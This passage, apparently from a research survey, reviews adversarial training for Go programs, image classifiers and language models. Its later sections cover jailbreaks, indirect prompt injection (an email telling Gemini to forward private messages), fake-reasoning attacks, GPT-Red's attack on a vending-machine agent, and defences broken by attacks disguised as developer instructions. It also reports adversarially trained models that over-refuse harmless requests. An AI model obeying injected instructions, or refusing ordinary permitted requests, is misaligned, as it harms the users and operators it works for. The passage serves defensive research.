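The learners from the nine rounds also improved against the adversary that Tseng and colleagues had trained separately against KataGo's December 2023 network. The improvement levelled off after the first four rounds, and this adversary won only 5% of games against the final learner. In terms of the hundred tricks, the learner had learned to block some that it had not met in training.

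But the learner had not learned to defend against the whole family of ring attacks. The position and size of the ring varied between attacks, as did the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player because the defence is the same, and Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily explain it to a novice. The learner had seen rings in many thousands of training games and still failed when an adversary found a new arrangement.

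They therefore also use a standard called *human robustness*, which a program meets if no opponent can lead it into a game-losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur who took over from the program at the right moment could almost always stop the attacks.

Small boards may be an exception. None of the cyclic or gift attacks worked on boards smaller than 11 by 11. KataGo's developer considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, so the program may be robust there because it plays almost perfectly. However, the adversaries were trained little on small boards, and more training might have produced attacks that work there.

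### Two explanations

Tseng and colleagues give two reasons why their training did not close the gap. One is that finding attacks takes a lot of compute. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much as training the learner. The learner could quickly adapt to any fixed adversary, so most of the compute went into producing the next one. If finding attacks took less compute, developers could train against many more of them. The researchers suggest latent adversarial training, which alters a network's internal activity instead of its inputs, as one possible way to do this.

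The other reason is that the learner generalises poorly from the attacks it meets. If it could learn to handle rings in general from a few examples, an adversary would not need to find every version. Tseng and colleagues do not know how to make the learner generalise this well. They mention other training methods, such as PSRO, that might discover and remove such weaknesses automatically. They also suggest defences that keep updating the program while attackers are learning to exploit it.

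The cyclic attacks are stronger evidence of poor generalisation than the gift attack, because KataGo's developer and the researchers had already supplied many examples of rings. A program that handled rings perfectly could still give away the two stones, so protecting it from the gift attack would probably require an adversary that also finds that weakness.

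## Does resistance to one kind of attack carry over to another?

Adversaries found the ring and gift attacks in Go one at a time. With image classifiers, researchers can define several kinds of attack in advance, train a learner against one and measure how well it withstands the others. The basic results date from 2017 to 2020. A 2025 study ran similar tests on language models of very different sizes.

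### Searching for the worst change

The usual limit for images, under which no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, is called an $L_\infty$ limit. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a typical limit is 8. Mądry and colleagues search for the worst permitted change with *projected gradient descent*, which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

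$x^t$ is the altered picture after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the learner's loss. Every pixel moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. With steps of 2, a pixel that started at 100 might go to 102, 104 and 106, then back to 104 if changes elsewhere in the picture mean that darkening it now raises the loss.

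Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but the losses were similar and none was far higher than the rest. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. If they were right, a learner that withstood this adversary would also withstand untried gradient attacks. They acknowledged that the search might miss isolated changes with a much higher loss.

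Their learner for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labelled 87% of unaltered pictures correctly and 46% of pictures under attack. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) compared the search for attacks with an exact check of every permitted change, using small networks that read handwritten digits. One network labelled 97.7% of digits correctly when attacked by the search, but the exact check found that only 96.7% would be labelled correctly under every permitted change. The search had therefore missed successful attacks on about 1% of the digits. The exact check took too long for larger changes or larger networks.

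### When training breaks the adversary

Repeating the search for every training picture is slow, so some developers use a single step that moves each pixel by the full limit. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 learner this way in 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for a seven-step adversary. They tested the learners with a 50-step attack.

| Training adversary | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the 50-step attack |
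|---|---|---|
| One step from the original picture | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step from a random permitted change | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues named the failure in the first row *catastrophic overfitting*, because robustness to multi-step attacks vanishes suddenly during training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) traced one such collapse. For about 22 passes through the training data, a multi-step adversary never raised the average loss more than 5% above the level the one-step adversary reached. Then, within a single pass, accuracy against multi-step attacks fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy against the one-step attacks used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only against the training adversary would have thought the model had become more robust.

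A single step finds the worst change only if the gradient stays the same throughout the permitted region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this by comparing the gradient at each picture with the gradient at a random permitted change to it. On their scale, 1 means the two point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. The gradient at the original picture no longer showed where the harmful changes lay, so the adversary's single step usually missed them. Training rewards a learner for lowering the losses that the adversary finds, and this learner had done so without removing the harmful changes.

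This failure occurred even in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter became an edge detector that greatly amplified faint noise, and switching that filter off raised the agreement between gradients from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped because training attacks need to cover the whole permitted region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting a ten-step adversary to changes that move every pixel by exactly the full limit. Learners trained against it labelled 50.6% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 50.5% for learners trained without the restriction. More varied attacks made no difference in this test, although a better search for attacks made a large difference. Random starts seem to help mainly by making the changes smaller on average, which keeps the gradient more reliable. Random starts only postponed the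 problem, because one-step training that used them also ended at 0% when the limit rose from 9 to 10.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse by penalising learners whose gradients vary within the permitted region. The penalty worked on CIFAR-10 even at a limit of 32, but training took about three times as long as with the plain one-step method.

### New pictures, same adversary

A learner trained against a good search may still fail against the same search on new pictures. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained learners against multi-step adversaries and tracked their errors on pictures left out of training. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under attack fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on the training pictures kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the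 error rate under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

This is the robust overfitting that Hanneke and Shaeiri hope voting methods might reduce. It differs from catastrophic overfitting in that the adversary still works, but the learner has fitted too closely to the altered versions of its training pictures. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty did not fix it, which supports treating the two as separate problems.

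The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early. This brought the standard method's error to 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method that had looked like a substantial advance. The 43.2% figure is slightly optimistic because they used the test images to choose when to stop.

### Other kinds of change

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested CIFAR-10 learners against three kinds of change. The first was the usual $L_\infty$ change, with a limit of 4. The second was an $L_1$ change, where the limit applies to the total over all pixels, so the adversary can alter a few heavily. The third was a small rotation and shift of the whole picture.

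A learner trained against $L_\infty$ changes labelled 71.0% of pictures correctly when the adversary could use only $L_\infty$ changes. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the adversary could choose either an $L_\infty$ or an $L_1$ change for each picture, and to 8.7% when it could choose either an $L_\infty$ change or a rotation. Protection carried over better from $L_1$ to $L_\infty$. A learner trained only against $L_1$ changes scored 53.4% against $L_\infty$ changes, while one trained only against rotations scored zero against $L_\infty$ changes.

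Tramèr and Boneh then trained learners on each picture using whichever of two kinds of change raised the learner's error more. Accuracy rose to 61.1% when the attacker could choose between $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes, and to 65.7% when the choice was between $L_\infty$ changes and rotations. The first figure could have reached 66.2% if training against both $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes had involved no trade-off. The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change.

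The learners had still not been trained against combined attacks. Tramèr and Boneh built an adversary that mixes a partial rotation with proportionally smaller changes to the pixels, which lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

On handwritten digits, training against several kinds of change also disabled a multi-step adversary. The learner's first layer learned to ignore any pixel fainter than a threshold. Most pixels in these pictures are black, and an $L_\infty$ change cannot lift them over the threshold. An $L_1$ change can, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so a search that follows gradients cannot detect that a larger change would work. The learner appeared robust until Tramèr and Boneh used gradient-free attacks, which cut its accuracy to about 50%. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture covered only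 attacks that rely on gradients, so this result does not refute it, but it does show that the conjecture left out attacks that can succeed where gradient-based ones fail.

### Can one defence cover both?

A learner may fail against a second kind of attack because training never showed it a better rule. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some tasks no better rule exists. In a simplified version of their example, each input has a label of +1 or −1 and two sources of evidence about it:

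- One strong feature equals the label.
- Each of 10,000 weak features equals the label times 0.02, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless, but their sum has the right sign about 98% of the time.

An $L_\infty$ attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.04 can reverse the average of the weak features but barely changes the strong one. An $L_1$ attacker whose changes can total up to 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but barely changes the average of the weak ones. A learner could therefore resist the first attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the second by relying on the weak ones.

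The learner cannot resist both attacks. Suppose the $L_\infty$ attacker alters an input whose label is +1. The strong feature still points to +1, but the weak ones now point to −1. The $L_1$ attacker can produce the same result from an input whose label is −1 by making the strong feature point to +1 while the weak ones still point to −1. The learner cannot tell from the input which attack took place, so any answer it gives is wrong in one of the two cases. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than guessing.

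Photographs probably differ from Tramèr and Boneh's example. A person can recognise a dog in both a slightly rotated picture and a slightly noisy one, so some rule handles both. Tramèr and Boneh also caution that their example is much simpler than real data. Still, the example shows that poor transfer isn't always caused by the training method, so before adding a second adversary it is worth asking whether any learner could withstand both.

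### Six attacks kept out of training

Kang and colleagues tested transfer more widely, with 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and six kinds of attack that they used only for testing: $L_1$ changes, warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of a picture, and artificial fog, snow and patterned noise. They optimised each attack against the learner under test. A score of 100 means that a learner is as accurate under an attack as the best learners trained against that attack. The table shows the results as they raised the limit on $L_\infty$ changes in training.

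| $L_\infty$ limit in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against $L_\infty$ attacks | Average score against the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness carried over, since even the mildest training more than doubled the held-out score. Up to a limit of 4, the $L_\infty$ and held-out scores rose together. Beyond 8, the learner kept improving against $L_\infty$ attacks but got worse against the held-out ones. A developer who tested only against $L_\infty$ attacks would have chosen a limit of 16 and lost almost five points of protection against the held-out attacks.

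The held-out score also depended on the training attack. Training against $L_2$ changes, in which the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes is kept under a limit, raised it to 50.7. The gain extended to warping, snow and patterned noise, which look nothing like $L_2$ changes, but not to fog. Training against $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ changes together took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. Learners trained directly against one of the held-out attacks still did much better, scoring above 80 on it.

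Training without an adversary can also help. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple alterations, raised a standard network's held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2. $L_2$ training raises the score much more, but at its best setting it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about ten percentage points, while AugMix slightly improved it.

Developers can also train against a broader threat model that contains many kinds of attack at once. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a threat model of all changes to a picture that people would not notice. It approximates these with LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, computed from the internal activity of a neural network. The paper reports that the resulting defences generalise to kinds of attack left out of training. This fits the theory, since the learner has prepared for attacks inside the training threat model.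 But the protection depends on how well LPIPS matches human perception, and it is not guaranteed to extend to visible changes such as the pirate's cropped boxing match.

### Do larger models generalise better?

Image research gave mixed evidence on whether larger learners would solve the problem of adversarial attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) cite work in which larger networks and more unlabelled training data improved robustness, but also two studies from 2023 and 2024 which concluded that scale alone would not fully solve the problem. They write that more than a decade of research had still not produced a reliable defence.

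Howe and colleagues tested language models, most of them adapted to choose between two labels. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. The six classification tasks were recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and saying which of two words is longer. A seventh task measured whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests.

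Each attack inserts a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) into the prompt. *RandomToken* tries random strings until one works. *GCG* uses the model's gradients to improve a string step by step. *BEAST* builds a string one token at a time without gradients. The attack success rate is the share of examples that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the film review task, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word length task.

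The researchers then trained the classifiers against GCG. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They gave GCG more steps as training went on, because the model became harder to attack. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% with more rounds. Larger models needed fewer examples to become equally robust, but more computation.

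| Attack in training | Attack in the test | How much robustness carried over |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | A lot, at every size |
| GCG | BEAST | A lot, at every size |
| RandomToken | GCG | A little for small models, less for large ones |
| GCG at the end of the prompt | GCG nine-tenths of the way through | Most of it for large models, often much less for small ones |
| GCG at the end of the prompt | GCG at the start | Not reliable at any size |

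The first three rows suggest that the strength of the training adversary matters more than whether the test attack uses the same method. BEAST works differently from GCG but is weaker, and training against GCG also protected against BEAST. Training against random strings gave little protection from GCG, whose success rate against small models fell only from above 95% to below 75%.

In the last two rows, only the attack's position changes. The larger models coped better with a small move, which is the study's clearest sign that scale helps a learner generalise to attacks it has not met. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model coped with this on spam, but not on the harder task of choosing the more harmless conversation. Models of every size failed when the string moved to the start, although Howe and colleagues ran that test only once per model because of its cost. The models may have learned to ignore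 strange text only near the end of a prompt, whereas a person told to ignore gibberish would probably do so wherever it appeared.

### The cost of attack and the cost of defence

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation each side needs. For each model, they plotted the computation spent on adversarial training, $D$, against the computation an attacker must spend on one input to have a 2% chance of success, $A$. On logarithmic scales, the slope $s$ of such a plot means that

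$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

If the slope $s$ were 1, doubling the resources used for defence would double the resources needed for an attack. In every model studied, $s$ was below 1. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a developer would have to use four times the resources to double what the attacker needs. An attacker who doubled their resources whenever the developer did would therefore succeed more and more often. The slope was even lower when the attack or the threat model differed from the one in training.

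However, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more resources to attack than to defend. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, which was about increasing the resources used on a single model.

The second finding is an extrapolation, since attackers still had the advantage at the largest size tested. Part of the trend arises because every attack has to run the model many times, and a larger model takes more compute to run. An attack method that needed less compute would shift the balance back towards the attacker, while generating training attacks with less compute would shift it towards the developer. Howe and colleagues suggest latent adversarial training for generating those attacks, as Tseng and colleagues did for Go.

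A developer trains the learner once to protect every input, while an attacker has to repeat the work for each input. But a 2% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many inputs.

These results come from classifiers, where a wrong answer is easy to recognise. In the refusal task, larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently harder to attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training those models had already received. All three attacks only inserted a string into the prompt, whereas an attacker talking to a chatbot can reword the whole request.

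## Do language models trained against attacking models resist new attacks?

A language model acting as the adversary can reword a whole request, invent a cover story or keep a conversation going, so it can try a far wider range of attacks than a procedure that inserts a string into a prompt. Since 2025 several groups have trained such adversaries together with the models they attack. In 2026 OpenAI did this at the scale of its commercial models and used the resulting adversary to train GPT-5.6.

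### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, whose prompt gets the model to provide something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read while working for the user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who regularly asks Google's Gemini to summarise new emails. An attacker who knows this sends an email telling Gemini to forward the person's private messages, and Gemini reads it along with the rest of the inbox.

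Such attacks can work because a model receives instructions and data in the same prompt and does not always tell them apart. One remedy is to train the model to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything the model reads in a document or on a web page. OpenAI calls it *direct prompt injection* when a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, for example by getting a chatbot to reveal a PIN that its developer told it to keep secret.

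Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve prompt injection, because an attacker can inject instructions for an ordinary task, such as forwarding emails. A model that would never write a racist joke or explain how to build a bomb may still follow them.

### Training both sides at once

*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its failures before anyone else does. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used a second language model as the adversary. They trained it by reinforcement learning, using a classifier of toxic text to supply the reward, and kept the target model fixed. Developers can then retrain the target on the attacks found and repeat the process, but the adversary will have adapted to the target as it was before retraining.

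In Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both sides, and both learn in every round. Because the game is zero-sum, Liu and colleagues can prove that, at an equilibrium, the judge would rate the learner's response to every possible prompt as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero. The learner can then guarantee itself zero by refusing everything, so its expected score at an equilibrium cannot be negative. If its response to some prompt scored below zero, the adversary could send that prompt every time and make the expected score negative, so no such prompt can exist at an equilibrium.

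This covers prompts that no adversary has tried, but only if training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard in practice. It also inherits the judge's mistakes.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both features of Self-RedTeam. Their method, AdvGame, trains the adversary and the learner as separate models, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe to release. They also think a zero-sum game makes the adversary's task too easy, because it can win by confusing the learner into producing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the adversary for getting the learner to treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. The judge compares two responses and picks the better one, which language models do more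 reliably than scoring a single response.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate models for the adversary and the learner. Its method, AdvGRPO, first trains the adversary alone against a fixed model, GPT-4.1. The adversary and the learner then take turns training for ten steps each. Without the adversary's head start, the learner soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. With sorting networks, the adversary had the advantage instead.

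### Results on outside benchmarks

All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on public prompt collections that their adversaries had not written. HarmBench and WildJailbreak include disguised harmful requests. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a set of older jailbreaks. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Linux process, and WildJailbreak has a similar harmless set.

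These results mean little without the untrained model's score. In *ACEA*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe a test in which a deliberately minimal defence had a perfect record over thirty rounds without blocking anything, because the model behind it refused all thirty attacks on its own. The table therefore gives each percentage before and after training, as measured by the group that developed the method.

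| Method | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | DAN attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8 → 16.1 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| AdvGame | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 100.0 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter adversary | 18.8 → 8.1 | 85.9 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 25.7 | 99.2 → 95.6 | 95.6 → 95.6 |
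| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter adversary | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 88.8 | 95.6 → 93.6 |

Every method reduced attack success on every benchmark, so the learners had learned to resist more than the particular prompts they trained on. The methods are harder to rank because the groups used different judges. The same untrained model failed on 18.8% of HarmBench attacks in one group's tests and 31.6% in another's. Bullwinkel and colleagues take their AdvGame figures from the earlier paper by Paulus and colleagues, and conclude that AdvGRPO answers more of the harmless XSTest requests. But in the earlier tests the model answered only 82.4% of those requests before any training, and AdvGame lowered that figure by little more than one point. Paulus and colleagues also tested a Self-RedTeam model and found no improvement on DAN, where Liu and colleagues had found a large one.

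The comparison between the two AdvGRPO adversaries is more reliable, since only the size of the adversary changed. Training against the larger one cut attack success by a further ten percentage points on WildJailbreak but by less than two on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their adversary used too narrow a range of disguises to prepare the learner for DAN.

AdvGame's much better result on DAN did not carry over to another learner. When Paulus and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, the attacks' success rate fell only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN, but from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak. WildJailbreak is closer to the training, because AdvGame's adversary rewrites plain requests from the same collection.

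### How much the learning adversary contributed

Paulus and colleagues also trained a learner against an adversary that learned to produce prompts in the right format but not to get better at jailbreaking. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell to 16.6%, compared with 8.5% when the adversary kept learning. On DAN it fell to 15.0%, compared with 10.3%. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore didn't require an adversary that kept learning, although using one roughly halved the remaining successful attacks on WildJailbreak.

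The judge's scoring method made a larger difference. When the judge scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time on WildJailbreak and 20.7% on DAN, even though the adversary was learning.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model. After training on a fixed set of attacks, 50.5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, the rates were nearly the same, at 10.4% and 10.6%. Both versions included extra training on ordinary conversations. Without it, self-play also did better on DAN, at 4.0% compared with 12.2%, but the model became much worse at following everyday instructions.

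### Attacks that respond to the learner

Because the benchmark prompts don't adapt to the learner, both groups also ran automated attacks that revise their prompts against the model being tested. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a request until it works. AdvGame training reduced PAIR's success rate against Qwen from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%. The success rate of GCG, which produces unreadable strings, fell less, from 61.6% to 25.3%. Paulus and colleagues designed the defence for attacks in readable text, the only kind AdvGame's adversary writes.

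Self-RedTeam trained models against single-message attacks, and it was even less effective against multi-turn attacks, which spread a request over several messages. X-Teaming, an attack that plans a conversation in advance and adapts as it goes, succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model 88% of the time before training and 80% after. PAIR's success rate on the same model fell from 30.5% to 18.5%.

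These attacks adapt their wording to the learner, but nobody redesigned them to exploit a particular defence. An attacker who studied AdvGame or Self-RedTeam might do considerably better.

### The effect on harmless requests

Harmless requests in the training data mostly prevented the learners from refusing everything, but some learners still became more likely to refuse certain harmless requests. The learner trained against the larger AdvGRPO adversary refused about one in nine of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with fewer than one in a hundred before training. AdvGame's Llama learner answered 69.9% of them, down from 98.8%, but it answered slightly more of the harmless XSTest requests than before. A developer who tested only one of these sets could easily misjudge how training changed the learner's response to harmless requests.

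Adversarial training can also make a model refuse far more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested a model that another group had defended with latent adversarial training. It almost never gave a harmful response, but it answered only 0.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 92.4% for the original Llama model.

General knowledge suffered less. The AdvGRPO learners scored within 0.2 percentage points of the original model on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

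### GPT-Red's threat model

OpenAI had been training adversaries of this kind since at least December 2025, when *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) described one that searched for injections against the company's web browser agent. (An *agent* is a model that takes actions, such as opening pages or running commands.) *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger successor, which started from GPT-5.5 and took about as much computation to train as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

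GPT-Red's main task is to write prompt injections. It can change either one tool response, such as a search result or the body of an email, or a small set of files the learner will read. It cannot change the user's instruction files or how the learner's tools work. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace, and it can test a limited number of drafts on the learner. After a test, it sometimes sees everything the learner did in response, including the probability the learner assigned to each word.

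The goals are to steal (simulated) private data, run untrusted code or delete files, as a real attacker might. OpenAI adapted the practice tasks from those it already used to teach its models web search, programming and office work, so the attacks occur during realistic jobs.

Testing drafts helps an adversary a great deal. In an early experiment, an adversary that revised its attack after each reply succeeded more often than one that used the same number of queries for independent attempts. GPT-Red can also write programs that generate and test many variants at once.

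### The joint training loop

GPT-Red trained alongside a group of learners. Each round had seven steps:

1. The training system selects a task and one of the learners.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the learner send a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tests them on the learner and submits one.
4. Programs and language models check whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
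5. The system inserts the attack and lets the learner carry on from that point.
6. Judges or programs score the outcome. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal, and the learner earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both sides.

The learner's reward depends on finishing the task, so it gains nothing by abandoning every task that looks suspicious. For the same reason, the game is usually not zero-sum. If the learner ignores the attack but doesn't complete the task correctly, both it and GPT-Red fail.

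The validity checks keep GPT-Red within its threat model. Without them, it could earn rewards by editing things that no outsider controls, and the learner would train on attacks it will never face. The checks may require an attack to match the format of a normal tool response or stay below a certain length. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must still contain the facts the user needs.

GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, and a judge measured how close the learner's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. The checks rejected prompts that already contained the forbidden information and only asked for a translation, since the answer would give the attacker no new information. They also rejected conversations that real users would be unlikely to have.

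OpenAI trained the adversary against a group of learners because an adversary trained against only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a smaller experiment, learners trained against an adversary that learned with them improved faster on held-out tests, and ended up more robust, than learners trained against a fixed language model, even when the fixed model could test its draft attacks.

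### How strong an adversary it became

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating a 2025 red-teaming competition whose tasks and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find types of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

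GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

This matters for the learner because an adversary that can handle unfamiliar systems probably misses fewer weaknesses. This does not show how well a learner will generalise from that adversary's attacks.

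### What OpenAI kept out of GPT-5.6's training

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the learners in the joint loop. The two stages could therefore fail for different reasons. GPT-Red might fail to find an attack, or GPT-5.6 might learn too little from the attacks it received.

Wallace and colleagues tested the second possibility by holding back three kinds of material from training. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For each broad type of task, such as web search, they also reserved one dataset for testing. They left out agentic coding altogether, so GPT-5.6 received no training injections in tasks where it edits files and runs commands.

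| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, unseen datasets and agentic coding | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% in every test, and 89% in the best |
| Repeat of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red, with live access to GPT-5.6 | Below 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks from the original competition | Human participants | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
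| Fake-reasoning attacks | An adversary that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |

The first row gives the clearest evidence of generalisation. Training on weak attacks gave GPT-5.6 substantial protection against strong ones, and training on other kinds of work gave it some protection in coding. But at the lower end of the range, nearly half of the attacks still worked. The test is harder than ordinary use because it uses attacks selected for their strength, and errors in the automatic grading prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests.

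GPT-Red had also practised in coding tasks, and its attacks in agentic coding may have deceived models in the same ways as its attacks elsewhere. GPT-5.6 could have learned to recognise these methods from attacks on its web searches. That would be useful generalisation to a new setting, but the attacks would still come from the same adversary.

A *fake-reasoning attack* imitates the private notes a model writes before answering, so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. An early version of GPT-Red and another research group discovered this approach independently. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% therefore measures resistance to a type of attack that GPT-Red had used. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, which could not change in response to GPT-5.6's new defences.

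GPT-5.6's improvement over GPT-5.1 also reflects many changes. GPT-5.6 is a more capable model, and OpenAI had been training the models in between against GPT-Red's predecessors.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that its greater robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests. Unlike the three academic papers, the announcement gives no figures for these tests.

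### The limits of testing with the training adversary

In the repeated competition, GPT-Red could revise its attacks based on GPT-5.6's responses, which makes the competition a harder test than replaying old prompts. But GPT-Red had also supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, so any kind of attack that GPT-Red never produces would be missing from both the training and the test.

GPT-Red had finished training before it faced GPT-5.6. It had practised against earlier models up to GPT-5.5, so its success rate may have fallen partly because the new model was unfamiliar. In Go, KataGo also seemed safe from the original cyclic adversary until that adversary resumed training. An equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would freeze it and train GPT-Red, or preferably a different adversary, against it.

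The human attacks are not limited to the kinds GPT-Red can find, but people wrote them for other models. GPT-5.6's perfect score shows that it resists a large set of known attacks, but not whether it would resist what the same people would have tried after seeing their first attempts fail.

A success rate just below 4% may still be enough for an attacker who can try many times. But OpenAI ran the test without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

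In addition to using GPT-Red, OpenAI brought in external testers before the general release of GPT-5.6 and used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work for many different harmful requests. Such a search can reveal weaknesses outside the injection tasks on which GPT-Red mainly trained.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

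Tests that use familiar attacks may overstate how well a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 earlier published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defence, the team chose the method they thought most likely to break it: reinforcement learning, gradients, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes changes, or human red teaming. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

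Three of the 12 defences trained a model on examples of attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test of agents, but Nasr and colleagues' search raised the figure to 96%. Their reinforcement learning attack broke Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, on every HarmBench request. It also succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. Many of the successful attacks were disguised as instructions from the system's developer.

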